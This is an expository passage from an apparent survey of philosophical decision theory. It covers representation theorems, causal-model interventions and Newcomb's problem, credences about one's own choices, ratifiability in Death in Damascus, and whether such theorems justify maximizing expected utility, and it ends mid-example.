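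We recover Jeffrey's theory by keeping only the prospects without an "if". We recover Savage's by keeping only the bundles, requiring every Yᵢ to be a fully specific outcome, and adding his assumptions that preferences between outcomes don't depend on the state and that every function from states to outcomes is an act. Bradley points out that the last assumption conflicts with making outcomes fully specific, for the same reason as in his life insurance example.

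Bradley concludes that Savage and Jeffrey have complementary theories about different kinds of prospect. In Newcomb's problem this leaves us with two candidates for what the agent is choosing:

- I take both boxes.
- If the opaque box is full, I take both boxes, and if it is empty, I take both boxes.

These sound equivalent, but Bradley's formulas give them different values. If we measure desirability in dollars, the first is worth 101,000, because its weights are conditional on taking both boxes. The second is worth 501,000, because its weights are the unconditional probabilities of "full" and "empty". For one-boxing, the values are 900,000 and 500,000. A follower of EDT ranks options by the value of the first kind of prospect, and a follower of CDT by the value of the second. The theorem covers both rankings but doesn't determine which one the agent should act on.

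A causal decision theorist can't identify options with just any bundle of conditionals, either. The bundle "If the predictor is right, I take both boxes, and if the predictor is wrong, I take both boxes" is again worth 101,000. The theorist still needs to know which antecedents are causally independent of the choice.

Bradley's proof relies on its own mitigation condition, which requires that, for any two prospects, we can add something to the first to make it exactly as desirable as the second. Joyce's asteroid example is a problem for this condition too. Bradley admits that the assumption is strong, but says it only makes the result easier to obtain.

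### Preferences over interventions

Economists and computer scientists have taken another approach, based on Judea Pearl's causal models. Such a model contains variables and, for each variable it explains, an equation that determines its value from its causes. To represent an intervention, we replace the equation for one variable, Y, with a constant, y, and leave the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes this as do(Y = y) and calls it "graph surgery", because it removes the arrows into Y from its usual causes.

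*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the example of a military draft lottery. If we observe that a man served in the army, we learn something about the social background that may have led him to join, but we learn nothing about it if a lottery sent him there.

*Causality* (Schenone 2017) derives a causal graph from an agent's preferences over pairs of a policy and a bet. The agent first picks a policy, which sets some variables to chosen values and leaves the others to nature, and then picks a bet on the variables left to nature. Schenone defines one variable as causing another if setting the first changes how the agent bets on the second while policy holds all the remaining variables fixed.

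Schenone assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility after each policy, and adds three axioms about how causes relate to beliefs:

- There are no causal cycles.
- The causes of a variable always carry information about it that no other cause makes redundant.
- If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent once we know the causes of both.

An agent obeys these axioms if and only if a causal graph represents their preferences, and there is only one such graph. With a further axiom, the beliefs the agent would have after an intervention agree with Pearl's calculations.

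Suppose choosing in Newcomb's problem counts as a policy that sets the variable "choice". The other variables are the agent's disposition, which the predictor examined, and the contents of the box. A two-boxer bets on the contents the same way whichever choice they set, so their graph has no arrow from choice to contents.

A one-boxer who regards their choice as evidence violates Schenone's first axiom if the model includes their disposition. Setting the disposition changes how they bet on the choice, and setting the choice changes how they bet on the disposition, even with the contents held fixed, so by Schenone's definition each causes the other. If the model leaves out disposition, the one-boxer can obey all the axioms, but their graph then has an arrow from choice to contents. Like Karni's theory, this attributes to them a causal belief they may not hold.

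### The theorem of Halpern and Piermont

*Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) derives both the causal model and expected utility from one set of axioms. The agent ranks interventions directly, including conditional ones such as "if the interest rate is 5%, borrow $1,000,000". Utility is assigned to complete descriptions of the variables, so there is no separate set of outcomes.

Indifference reveals what the agent thinks an intervention would cause. Suppose that, in some fully described situation, a central banker is indifferent between raising the interest rate and raising the interest rate while also setting unemployment to 6%. The second intervention adds nothing for them, so we can infer that they expect the higher rate to result in 6% unemployment. The axioms are:

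| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| A1, Cancellation | If two lists of actions call for the same interventions, equally often, in every situation, the agent can't find each action on one list at least as good as its counterpart on the other and strictly prefer one of them. |
| A2, Model Uniqueness | The agent has no doubt about the equations, so the external factors settle the value of every variable. |
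| A3, Definiteness | After any intervention, every other variable has some value. |
| A4, Centeredness | Setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing else. |
| A5, Recursivity | There are no causal loops. |

An agent obeys A1 to A5 if and only if it ranks interventions by expected utility, given some causal model, probability function over external factors and utility function. The model may not be unique. If the banker doesn't care whether unemployment is 5% or 6%, we can't tell from their preferences which they expect. Halpern and Piermont therefore strengthen A3 to require that exactly one value passes the indifference test, and prove that this is necessary and sufficient for the causal model to be unique wherever the external factors have positive probability. This result doesn't cover the probabilities or utilities.

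In a simple model of Newcomb's problem, the external factors are the agent's disposition and whether the predictor reads it correctly. Without intervention, the agent's choice follows that disposition.

| Disposition | Predictor | Probability | Opaque box | do(one box) | do(both boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Reads it correctly | 0.45 | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| One box | Misreads it | 0.05 | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
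| Both boxes | Reads it correctly | 0.45 | Empty | $0 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes | Misreads it | 0.05 | Full | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

If we observe that the agent takes one box, only the first two rows remain possible, so the box is full with probability 0.9. If we set the choice to one box, all four rows remain possible, so the box is full with probability 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. The intervention removes the link between disposition and choice, so the choice is no longer evidence about the prediction. The expected payoffs are $500,000 for do(one box) and $501,000 for do(both boxes).

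A one-boxer may agree that, in each of these situations, taking both boxes would leave the contents unchanged and yield $1,000 more. If so, they should prefer "take both if this is the situation" to "take one if this is the situation" for every situation. Cancellation then requires them to prefer taking both boxes unconditionally. This is the dominance argument with interventions in place of Savage's acts. One-boxers can avoid this conclusion by rejecting Cancellation or by denying that their choice is an intervention.

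The theorem is also limited to single decisions, not sequences of them, and A2 excludes anyone who is unsure how the world works. Ambuehl and colleagues say that testing Schenone's theory or Halpern and Piermont's would require people to make an impractically large number of choices. They contrast both with a 2025 theorem by Andrew Ellis and Heidi Thysen, in which the agent controls only one variable, such as how hard to work, and cares about only one outcome, such as pay. This setup is closer to most real decisions, but the theorem assumes that people make no mistakes in fitting their causal models to data.

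*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) applies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to people who care about what would have happened as well as what did. Such a person ranks lotteries over lists of what each option would yield. Their preferences over these lotteries can satisfy the axioms even if they appear to violate them when judged only by what the person actually receives. In Newcomb's problem, one list might be $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,001,000 for taking both. But the probabilities in each lottery are given, so the theorem doesn't settle whether they should vary with the agent's choice.

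### Whether a choice is an intervention

The table for Newcomb's problem gives CDT's answer because it models choosing as an intervention on the choice. If we intervene on the disposition instead, the predictor's reading changes too. Setting everyone's disposition to one-boxing yields an average of $900,000, and setting it to two-boxing yields $101,000. These are EDT's figures, although the calculation uses the same causal model and only ordinary causal influence.

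CDT cuts the connection between an agent's disposition and its action, so it treats the prediction as fixed. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) argues that CDT's causal map therefore leaves out the agent's own way of deciding, and that CDT can't recognize when someone else's action is correlated with that way of deciding.

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) includes the decision theory an agent follows as a variable in the model. EDT and CDT keep their usual definitions, with CDT evaluating an act by intervening on it. But to judge how well a decision theory performs, Sjölander intervenes on the decision theory variable and asks what would happen if a whole population followed that theory, perhaps as a result of education. If we treat disposition in the table as the agent's decision theory, a population of one-boxers does much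 better by this standard. A causal decision theorist can accept the calculation and reply that someone standing in front of the boxes is choosing an act and can no longer choose what the predictor saw.

A real intervention on the choice would also change what EDT recommends. Suppose the agent chooses by tossing a coin, and the predictor cannot foresee the result. Taking one box is then no evidence about the contents, so a follower of EDT will hope for the result that has them take both. They favour one-boxing in the original problem because they think their choice comes from the disposition that the predictor examined. A causal decision theorist can agree that it does. They cut the link between disposition and choice to calculate what the choice would cause, which does not imply that the choice itself has no causes.

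The claim that we should evaluate a choice as an intervention is therefore a substantive assumption that a causal model cannot establish by itself. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) finds a related difficulty for actions in general. It proves that no non-circular interpretation of actions as interventions can meet all of several reasonable-looking conditions. One of these conditions is that if we can interpret an action as two different interventions, the model must predict the same results for both.

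## Credences about one's own choice

In several earlier examples of Newcomb's problem, the predictor was right 90% of the time and the agent thought they were equally likely to take one box or both. CDT's expected payoffs depended on how likely the agent thought each choice was. Some decision theorists think that people should not assign probabilities to the options they are still choosing between.

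### Spohn's principle

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, holds that an adequate quantitative model of decision must not contain any subjective probabilities for acts, even implicitly, except trivial ones such as the probability of an act given itself. An act is anything the model treats as completely under the agent's control, so walking across town can count as an act if the model ignores possible obstacles.

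His main reason is that such probabilities have no role in choosing. People choose the act they like best, however probable it is, so we couldn't infer the probabilities from their choices or preferences. We can't infer them from bets either. The odds at which I would bet on rain show how likely I think rain is. But if you offer me a bet that I will do something, I can make sure of winning, so I only need to ask whether the prize is big enough to make doing it my best option.

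People do say things like "It's very unlikely that I'll wear shorts outdoors next winter". Spohn thinks this means I am unlikely to face a decision in which wearing shorts would be best, for example because the weather is warm or someone offers me 1,000 marks. Once I have to decide whether to put them on, the remark is out of place.

The principle has a consequence for states that are correlated with acts. In Newcomb's problem, the laws of probability imply that

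P(one box) = [P(full) − P(full | both boxes)] / [P(full | one box) − P(full | both boxes)]

If P(full | one box) is 0.9, P(full | two boxes) is 0.1 and P(full) is 0.5, the probability of taking one box is (0.5 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5. If P(full) is 0.3 instead, the probability of taking one box is 0.25. So anyone who has these three probabilities also has a probability for their own choice.

Someone who obeys Spohn's principle must therefore do without some of these probabilities. They could keep the two conditional probabilities, which are all that EDT's formula needs, or only P(full), which is all that Lewis's formula needs. Spohn favours a model that Fishburn published in 1964, which has a separate probability function for each act and no unconditional probabilities. He doubted that anyone could prove a satisfactory representation theorem for it, because deriving even one probability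 function from preferences seemed remarkable to him, and this model requires a whole family of them. Karni has since proved theorems that derive such families from preferences over pairs of actions and bets.

The principle alone does not settle Newcomb's problem. In 1978 Spohn used it to defend two-boxing, arguing that the forecast comes before the choice, so its probability should not vary with the choice. By 2012, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was arguing that CDT recommends one-boxing if the causal model separates the decision from its execution.

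### Levi's bet

The philosopher Isaac Levi summed up a similar view as "deliberation crowds out prediction". In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), he distinguishes the weak thesis that people who are choosing must regard every option as a serious possibility from the strong thesis that they should not assign probabilities to their options at all.

His argument for the strong thesis combines the weak thesis with a bet. Suppose you prefer tea to coffee, and someone offers you a ticket that pays $100 if you choose tea. You should be willing to pay any price up to $100, because you can buy the ticket and then choose tea. If this price measures your credence, you are certain that you will choose tea. Coffee is then no longer a serious possibility, so by the weak thesis it is no longer an option. The same reasoning eliminates every option except the best ones, so a theory of rational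 choice has no options left to rule out.

Levi thinks credences about one's options are useless if we can't use them to calculate expected values, though he does not claim they are inconsistent. He concludes that theories like Savage's and Fishburn's survive, but that Jeffrey's theory and CDT are in trouble insofar as they conflict with each other. He also uses the thesis against Peter Hammond's argument for the completeness axiom, in which Hammond treats a plan for a series of choices as equivalent to a single option.

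The argument depends on equating credences with betting rates, as Levi acknowledges. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, rejects this step. The ticket gives you an extra reason to choose tea, so the price you would pay for it does not measure how likely you thought you were to choose tea before the offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares such a bet to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. This seems a good reply, since we don't usually conclude that a liquid has no temperature because our thermometer warms it.

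### Trying, deciding and believing

In *The Rationality of Probabilities for Actions in Decision Theory*, Ledwig objects to Spohn's assumption that agents have complete control over their actions. Someone who owns little more than 10,000 marks would not risk that sum to win 30 marks by betting that they will go to see a film, because something might prevent them from going. Most of us could at best try to run 100 metres in 9 seconds, however large the prize. Jeffrey's theory allows for incomplete control by treating an act as a try, which makes a result more probable without guaranteeing it. Ledwig concludes that people do have probabilities for their actions, given the decision situation they are in.

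These examples show that we can be unsure whether we will succeed in what we choose to do. Spohn could reply that the principle still holds for trying, or for deciding. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, argues that the principle is best applied to actions the agent can perform now, which excludes wearing shorts next winter.

Joyce also defends credences about one's own decisions, a position Liu and Price (2019) set out in detail in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. He agrees that "I will probably do this, so I should" is a bad argument. But he thinks beliefs about one's own decisions are special because they are self-fulfilling. As I become more confident that I will decide on tea, my confidence helps bring the decision about and so provides evidence for itself. While deliberating, I may therefore set aside earlier evidence about what I am likely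 to do, such as my record of ordering coffee. Joyce calls this "evidential autonomy".

In his last work, Jeffrey came to doubt that Newcomb problems are real decisions, because the correlation seems to prevent agents from seeing their choices as free. Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, replies that agents can create new evidence about what they will do, and this evidence can outweigh any earlier correlation between acts and states.

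Liu and Price think much of this dispute is about words. Frank Ramsey's 1926 theory, which pioneered deriving credences from bets, had no place for a credence about a bet one is still deciding whether to accept. Ramsey would say that a deliberator is forming an intention, and only afterwards acquires a belief about what they will do. Joyce counts the half-formed intention as already involving a belief. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) also separates the two, arguing that a decision gives you a view of your own future based on your reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek rejects the ban on credences about one's own choice and suggests many theoretical roles for them.

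Whether we use Ramsey's vocabulary or Joyce's, a causal decision theorist still needs to know which value to use for the probability of an act. Joyce says that this probability should not enter into the calculation of the act's own expected utility. It does not appear in Lewis's formula, but when acts and states are correlated, it affects the result through the probabilities of the states.

### Which theorems supply these credences

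Savage's theorem never assigns probabilities to the agent's own choices. It assigns probabilities only to events, which are sets of states. When the states in Newcomb's problem are "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty", the agent could take one box in either state. No set of states therefore contains exactly the cases in which they take one box, so "I take one box" is not an event.

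Savage's theorem gives no probabilities to acts because it defines them as functions from states to outcomes. A decision table compares what different acts would lead to in the same state, so at least one state must be compatible with both doing and not doing something. Doing it then does not correspond to any set of states, and the theorem assigns probabilities only to sets of states. Dropping Savage's requirement that states be independent of acts does not change this. Drèze's theorem lets the probabilities of states vary with the agent's behaviour, and it still gives no probability to the acts.

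Spohn would welcome this result, but it is awkward for anyone who wants Savage's theorem to show that all of a rational person's beliefs obey the laws of probability. The theorem leaves out beliefs about acts and, for the same reason, many beliefs about outcomes, such as how likely I am to end up with $1,000,000. It would also be strange if these beliefs didn't exist during deliberation, because I could have been 95% sure yesterday that I would order coffee today, and be sure tomorrow that I had, but have no credence about it while deciding whether to order it.

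The Jeffrey–Bolker theory assigns a probability to "I take one box", but the agent's preference ranking may not determine what it is. For the agent who thinks one-boxing and two-boxing are equally likely and cares only about money, the transformations that preserve a Jeffrey–Bolker ranking can change the probability of one-boxing to anything strictly between about 0.10 and 0.90. So Spohn is mostly right that preferences don't reveal such probabilities, even in a theory that includes them. Joyce's theorem does yield a single probability, because it also uses a likelihood ranking.

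### When the agent is certain

Suppose an agent has decided to take both boxes and gives this a probability of one. In Jeffrey's theory, "I take both boxes" then has a desirability of $101,000, the same as the tautology. The desirability of taking one box is undefined, because calculating P(full | one box) would mean dividing zero by zero. Jeffrey set such values to zero by convention. Critics complained that an agent who becomes certain of doing what they most prefer thereby becomes indifferent between doing it and the status quo.

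Jeffrey replied that we should distinguish the agent's desirabilities before and after they make up their mind. The tautology can be worth more to them afterwards, which would show that they see themselves as better off. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* accepts this, but points out that a problem remains if I am sure that I will do A because it is better than B, and also think that B is better than C. Jeffrey's theory then gives B and C the same conventional value, because I am sure that I will do neither.

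Joyce's remedy is to use Rényi–Popper measures, which treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio. Write P(X // C) for the probability of X given C. For each condition C, this is an ordinary probability function that gives C itself a probability of one, and different conditions are connected by the rule

P(X & Y // C) = P(X // C) · P(Y // X & C)

None of this requires C to have a positive probability. The agent who is certain of taking both boxes can still have P(full // one box) = 0.9, so the news value of one-boxing is $900,000. Joyce's theorem covers this version of EDT, but Bolker's does not.

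These measures represent only indicative suppositions. The same agent thinks the box is 10% likely to be full, since they are sure they will take both. Subjunctively supposing that they take one box does not change this probability, so one-boxing has a causal expected value of $100,000, compared with $101,000 for two-boxing.

### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, CDT favours two-boxing whatever the agent's credence about their choice. Gibbard and Harper described a case in which CDT's ranking of the options reverses as that credence changes. A man in Damascus knows that he has an appointment with Death at midnight, and he can stay there or go to Aleppo. He will survive only if he and Death are in different cities. Death has already predicted where he will be.

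Say that Death is right 90% of the time about each choice, and that survival is worth 1 and dying 0. Let a be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. The probability that Death is in Damascus is then 0.1a + 0.9(1 − a) = 0.9 − 0.8a, and this is the causal value of going to Aleppo. The following table also shows the value of each option on the hypothesis that he makes a particular choice:

| | Hypothesis: I go to Aleppo | Hypothesis: I stay | No hypothesis |
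|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.8a |
| Stay in Damascus | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.8a |

If a is below 1/2, Aleppo is better, and if a is above 1/2, Damascus is better. So the more confident he becomes that he will go to one city, the more he prefers the other. But a follower of EDT is indifferent between the cities whatever a is, because each choice has a value of 0.1 given that he makes it.

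All the representation theorems assume a single fixed ranking. They can still represent the man's preferences at any one moment. When a is 0.2, for example, he prefers Aleppo, and his preferences among bets can reveal a credence of 0.74 that Death is in Damascus. When a is 0.6, he prefers Damascus and that credence is 0.42. Both rankings can satisfy all the axioms with the same utilities. If they were combined into one ranking, he would prefer each city to the other. But the theorems do not determine how his credences should change, or when he should stop deliberating and act.

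Armendt's theorem for CDT can represent somewhat more, because it uses preferences under hypotheses. As the man deliberates, he revises the weights he gives to the two hypotheses, which changes only the last column of the table.

### Ratifiable choices

Jeffrey proposed that people should make "ratifiable" decisions. A decision is ratifiable if the chosen act would still look best by the probabilities the agent would have after finally deciding on it. He hoped this would make his theory agree with CDT, and in Newcomb's problem it does. Whichever decision the agent has made, actually taking both boxes then looks $1,000 better, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

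Jeffrey later conceded that the two theories still disagree in some cases. Joyce argues that the reasons for caring about ratifiability are causal anyway. Paul Weirich and William Harper adapted ratifiability to CDT by evaluating each option on the hypothesis that the agent takes it. In the table, an option is ratifiable if it has the highest value in its own column.

Neither city passes this test. One proposed solution is to let the man toss a coin. This gives him a 50% chance of survival if Death can't predict how the coin will land. Tossing the coin is ratifiable if Death is also equally likely to wait in either city for someone who tosses a coin. If Death always waited for such people in Aleppo, the man would do better to stay in Damascus than to toss the coin.

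### Deliberating to an equilibrium

In deliberational versions of CDT, which Brian Skyrms and Ellery Eells pioneered, agents use the expected utilities they have calculated to revise their credences about what they will do. Suppose that at each step the man raises a, his credence that he will go to Aleppo, by a quarter of Aleppo's advantage over Damascus in expected utility. If a starts at 0.2, Aleppo is ahead by 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, so a rises to 0.32. It then rises to 0.392 and about 0.435, and approaches 1/2, where the two cities are equally good. This convergence depends on how fast he adjusts. If he moved by 1.25 times the advantage, a would alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

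In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce uses this approach to answer Andy Egan. In one of Egan's cases, an assassin knows that pulling the trigger would be evidence of a brain lesion that ruins his aim. If he is initially confident that he won't pull it, he will think he probably doesn't have the lesion, and CDT seems to recommend shooting. Joyce replies that Egan makes the assassin choose before the assassin has taken into account everything he knows about what his act would cause. As he becomes more inclined to shoot, he should also become more confident that he has the lesion and would miss.

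It is less clear what someone should do on reaching equilibrium. When a is 1/2, CDT permits the man to go to either city. But once he decides on Aleppo and a approaches 1, he will wish he had chosen Damascus. Frank Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the rationality of the choice, but Joyce disagrees. Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation should end with the choice of an option, but an equilibrium is only a set of credences.

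Gallow and David Barnett propose comparing degrees of ratifiability instead. With two options, we find an option's degree by assuming the agent takes it and subtracting the other option's value from its value. For Aleppo this gives 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and Damascus gets the same figure, so the two are tied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Gallow also argues that a decision theory that removes instability must reject the sure-thing principle. If so, Savage's theorem would not apply to such a theory.

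### When the choice depends on the menu

If a person's choices come from a single ordering, any option they choose from a large menu must be at least as good as each alternative when only those two are available. Causal decision theorists can violate this condition when their acts are correlated with states of the world.

Suppose a predictor has sealed a card marked "rock", "paper" or "scissors" in an envelope, and you play against the card for $100. The card matches your choice with probability 0.9 and is each of the other two with probability 0.05, whatever options you have. Suppose first that you can play only rock or paper. On the hypothesis that you choose rock, the card is probably rock, so playing paper has an expected value of $85 and playing rock has an expected value of zero. On the hypothesis that you choose paper, playing paper has an expected value of zero and playing rock loses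 $85 on average. Paper is $85 better either way, so CDT recommends it whatever your credences about your choice. Paper is also the only ratifiable option and has the higher degree of ratifiability.

By the same reasoning, CDT recommends scissors from a menu of paper and scissors, and rock from a menu of scissors and rock. These choices form a cycle, so no ordering can produce them. With all three options available, none is ratifiable. Deliberation is in equilibrium when you think you are equally likely to choose each, and all three then have an expected value of zero.

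The cycle arises because removing an option changes how likely you think you are to choose the others, which changes your credences about the card. EDT avoids the cycle because it uses only the probability of each card given your choice, which is the same on every menu. EDT assigns each option a value of zero on every menu.

A causal decision theorist can reply that a change of menu is new evidence, and that we should not expect preferences to stay the same when the evidence changes. This is a reasonable defence of the choices, but it limits how the theorems apply to them. Savage explained preferring one act to another as being disposed to choose it if those were the only two available. On that interpretation, an agent who follows CDT in this game has cyclic preferences, which violate Savage's first axiom. We can avoid this by interpreting preference as how the agent compares the options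 now, given their present credences. Savage's theorem can then represent the agent on each menu separately, but the probabilities derived on one menu may not predict what the agent would choose from another.

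## Whether the theorems give a reason to maximize expected utility

If someone's preferences obey Savage's axioms, then there are a probability function and a utility function that together reproduce their ranking of acts. This alone does not show that the person has those probabilities and utilities, or that choosing any other way would be irrational.

### Other numbers for the same preferences

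Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences that fit the expected utility formula also fit formulas in which degrees of belief break the laws of probability. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a version of his example. If someone's probability of rain is 0.3, multiplying all their probabilities by 9 and adding 1 gives 3.7 for rain, 7.3 for no rain and 10 for a certainty. These numbers are not probabilities on any scale, because 3.7 and 7.3 do not add up to 10.

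We can compensate by changing the rule for evaluating options. The usual rule adds up probability times utility for each possible outcome. The new rule adds up c × u − u, where c is the new number and u is the utility. A bet worth 10 if it rains and nothing otherwise then scores 3.7 × 10 − 10 = 27, and a sure gain of 2 scores 10 × 2 − 2 = 18. Their ordinary expected utilities are 3 and 2. The new scores are always nine times the old ones, so both rules rank all options the same way.

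Other alternatives differ more from the original. Someone might believe in rain to degree 0.09 and in no rain to degree 0.49, the squares of 0.3 and 0.7, but have an attitude to risk that makes them use the square roots of these numbers as weights. Their preferences would again be the same. Someone with quite different probabilities could also have the same preferences, if their utilities depended on the state in a way that made up for the difference, as in the earlier example of bets on illness.

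### From "as if" to "ought"

Meacham and Weisberg's *Rejecting Representationalism* (the preprint of their 2011 article) compares the theorem's conclusion to the fact that we can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller. In another example, Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility and obeys the axioms. He then acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but somehow keeps his own preferences. The theorem still gives him the same probabilities and utilities, although he no longer maximizes expected utility.

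Getting from "can be represented as maximizing" to "maximizes" requires a further premise, that the probabilities and utilities in the representation are the ones the person actually has. The philosopher David Christensen called this premise Representation Accuracy. Meacham and Weisberg argue that it is either unjustified or uninteresting.

If the premise is a claim about psychology, we have no evidence for it. It concerns people who obey all the axioms, and real people do not. For example, many of us would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. We can only guess how the minds of perfectly consistent people would work. If the premise is true by definition, then anyone who has "probabilities" and "utilities" in this sense maximizes expected utility. Nobody could violate the norm, and people who break the axioms would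 have no probabilities or utilities for it to apply to.

One could settle for the weaker conclusion that people should choose as if they were maximizing expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this only repeats the first premise, that preferences ought to obey the axioms. The weaker conclusion also permits odd behaviour, such as that of their character Jones, who wants nothing more than to drink a glass of whisky but pours it down the sink. By this standard, Jones has done nothing wrong if his preferences match those of a puritan who maximizes expected utility.

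Their objection seems correct, but a theorem can still be useful to someone who accepts only the weaker conclusion. They can learn from it what accepting the axioms commits them to, which may surprise them.

When acts and states are correlated, even the weaker conclusion is ambiguous, because one-boxers and two-boxers can each choose as if maximizing expected utility on a suitable table. EDT and CDT both have theorems, so the argument that we should follow a rule because it has a representation theorem would support both.

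### Replies that start from belief

Realists about belief hold that degrees of belief are real psychological states that help to cause preferences, but they don't have to treat every alternative representation as a rival. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* favours "structural realism", on which some very different numbers can describe the same state of mind. For example, we could replace each probability p with 10 to the power p. If rain has probability 0.3, rain would get about 2, no rain about 5 and a certainty 10, and we would multiply the numbers for exclusive possibilities instead of adding them. A structural realist counts this, like Zynda's version, as a change of notation.

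But structural realists think that someone whose degree of belief in rain is 0.09 differs from someone whose degree of belief is 0.3, even if they have all the same preferences. So for structural realists it is a real question which of these people we should be, and the axioms on preference don't determine the answer.

Christensen tried to answer it by replacing Representation Accuracy with the norm that if you are more confident of B than of A, you ought to prefer staking a prize on B. He argued that, for anyone who obeys the axioms, only one set of degrees of belief satisfies this norm, and that it obeys the laws of probability. Meacham and Weisberg show that this does not follow. By the theorem, only one *probability function* fits, but any other assignment of numbers that puts propositions in the same order fits equally well. Their example is 1/(1 − p) − 2, which turns 0.3 into about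 −0.57 and 0.7 into about 1.33, neither of which can be a probability.

Zynda's own response was that there are facts about which things a person considers more likely than others, but not about how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that we need facts about how much more likely to explain behaviour. You would not hesitate to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might have to think about whether to stake it on Bush being an alien or on Dick Cheney being one.

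Joyce's theorems also start from a likelihood ranking, so they rule out more of the alternatives. If someone says that illness is less likely than a coin landing heads, we can't attribute the opposite opinion to them and adjust their utilities to match. However, squaring all of a person's probabilities preserves every comparison of likelihood. Joyce's uniqueness result covers only probability functions, so it doesn't exclude the person with 0.09 and 0.49.

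To criticize that person, we need a separate reason why degrees of belief should be probabilities. Joyce offered one in 1998, based on closeness to the truth. Suppose we measure the inaccuracy of someone's beliefs by adding up the squares of their distances from the truth, where a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0:

| | If it rains | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs of 0.09 and 0.49 | 0.91² + 0.49² ≈ 1.07 | 0.09² + 0.51² ≈ 0.27 |
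| Beliefs of 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98 | 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 |

Joyce proved that, on any measure of accuracy meeting certain conditions, for every set of beliefs that breaks the laws of probability there is another that obeys them and is more accurate however the world turns out. This argument doesn't involve preferences, so it leaves open why anyone should use their probabilities to calculate expected utilities.

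### Expected utility without a representation theorem

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, starts with probabilities and utilities and builds up the preferences that a person ought to have. His first principle, a cautious form of dominance, is that you should prefer one act to another if its outcome is better in every state. He then adds principles about when to be indifferent. If you ought to prefer A to B and to be indifferent between B and C, you ought to prefer A to C, so each new indifference extends the ranking. At each stage he proves that the additions don't contradict earlier preferences.

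The most important additional principle is that you should be indifferent between two acts if each is better than the other by the same amount, in sets of states that are equally likely. Suppose a gamble pays $12 if a fair coin lands heads and $2 if it lands tails, and each dollar is worth one unit of utility. The gamble is $5 better than a sure $7 on heads and $5 worse on tails, so you should be indifferent between them. Since a sure $7 is better than a sure $6 in every state, you should prefer the gamble to a sure $6, which agrees with their expected utilities of 7 and 6. Easwaran shows that, given numerical probabilities and utilities, these principles yield all the preferences that expected utility theory does between acts of finite expected value.

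This avoids the gap that Meacham and Weisberg found, because the probabilities and utilities are the agent's own from the start. The agent also doesn't need to have preferences about Savage's imaginary acts, as long as there is a fact about what they ought to prefer. But the argument depends heavily on the trade-off principle, which anyone who is averse to risk as such will reject. Easwaran allows for this, suggesting that one could replace the principle without rebuilding the rest of the theory.

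Newcomb's problem raises a difficulty at an earlier stage, when we match the states of different acts. Easwaran doesn't assume that all acts have the same states. If one act involves tossing a coin and another rolling a die, we have to say which states correspond, for example heads with odd numbers and tails with even ones. He considers Frederick Schick's proposal that one-boxing and two-boxing have separate states which we merely describe in the same words. If "full" for one act corresponds to "full" for the other, dominance favours two-boxing. If the states correspond according to whether the predictor is right, neither act dominates, but the trade-off principle favours one-boxing when "right" has a probability of 0.9. Easwaran leaves open which correspondence is correct, so applying his method requires the same choice as applying Savage's theorem.

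### Riches in the long run

An older defence of maximizing expected utility is that it works out well in the long run. By the laws of large numbers, someone who makes many independent choices will very probably get a total utility close to the sum of the choices' expected utilities. Easwaran objects that a good series of choices can contain bad ones, and that no finite series guarantees a good total. We would still need a reason to prefer a high probability of doing well to a small chance of doing spectacularly.

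When acts and states are correlated, we also have to decide which long run to consider. If many people face Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, the one-boxers average $900,000 and the two-boxers $101,000. Ahmed's main argument for one-boxing, known as "Why ain't you rich?", is that its return is foreseeably better.

*Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post about Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, replies that we should compare only people who faced the same choice. A one-boxer who got $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000, while most two-boxers could choose only between $1,000 and nothing. Among people whose opaque boxes had the same contents, two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers. Similarly, the fact that people who fly first class are richer than people who fly economy is no reason to buy a first-class ticket.

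The same kind of statistics can count against EDT. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, dismisses the challenge to CDT, and the blog post describes one of his examples. You must bet on a baseball game that the Yankees win 90% of the time and the Red Sox 10%:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | $1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | $2 |

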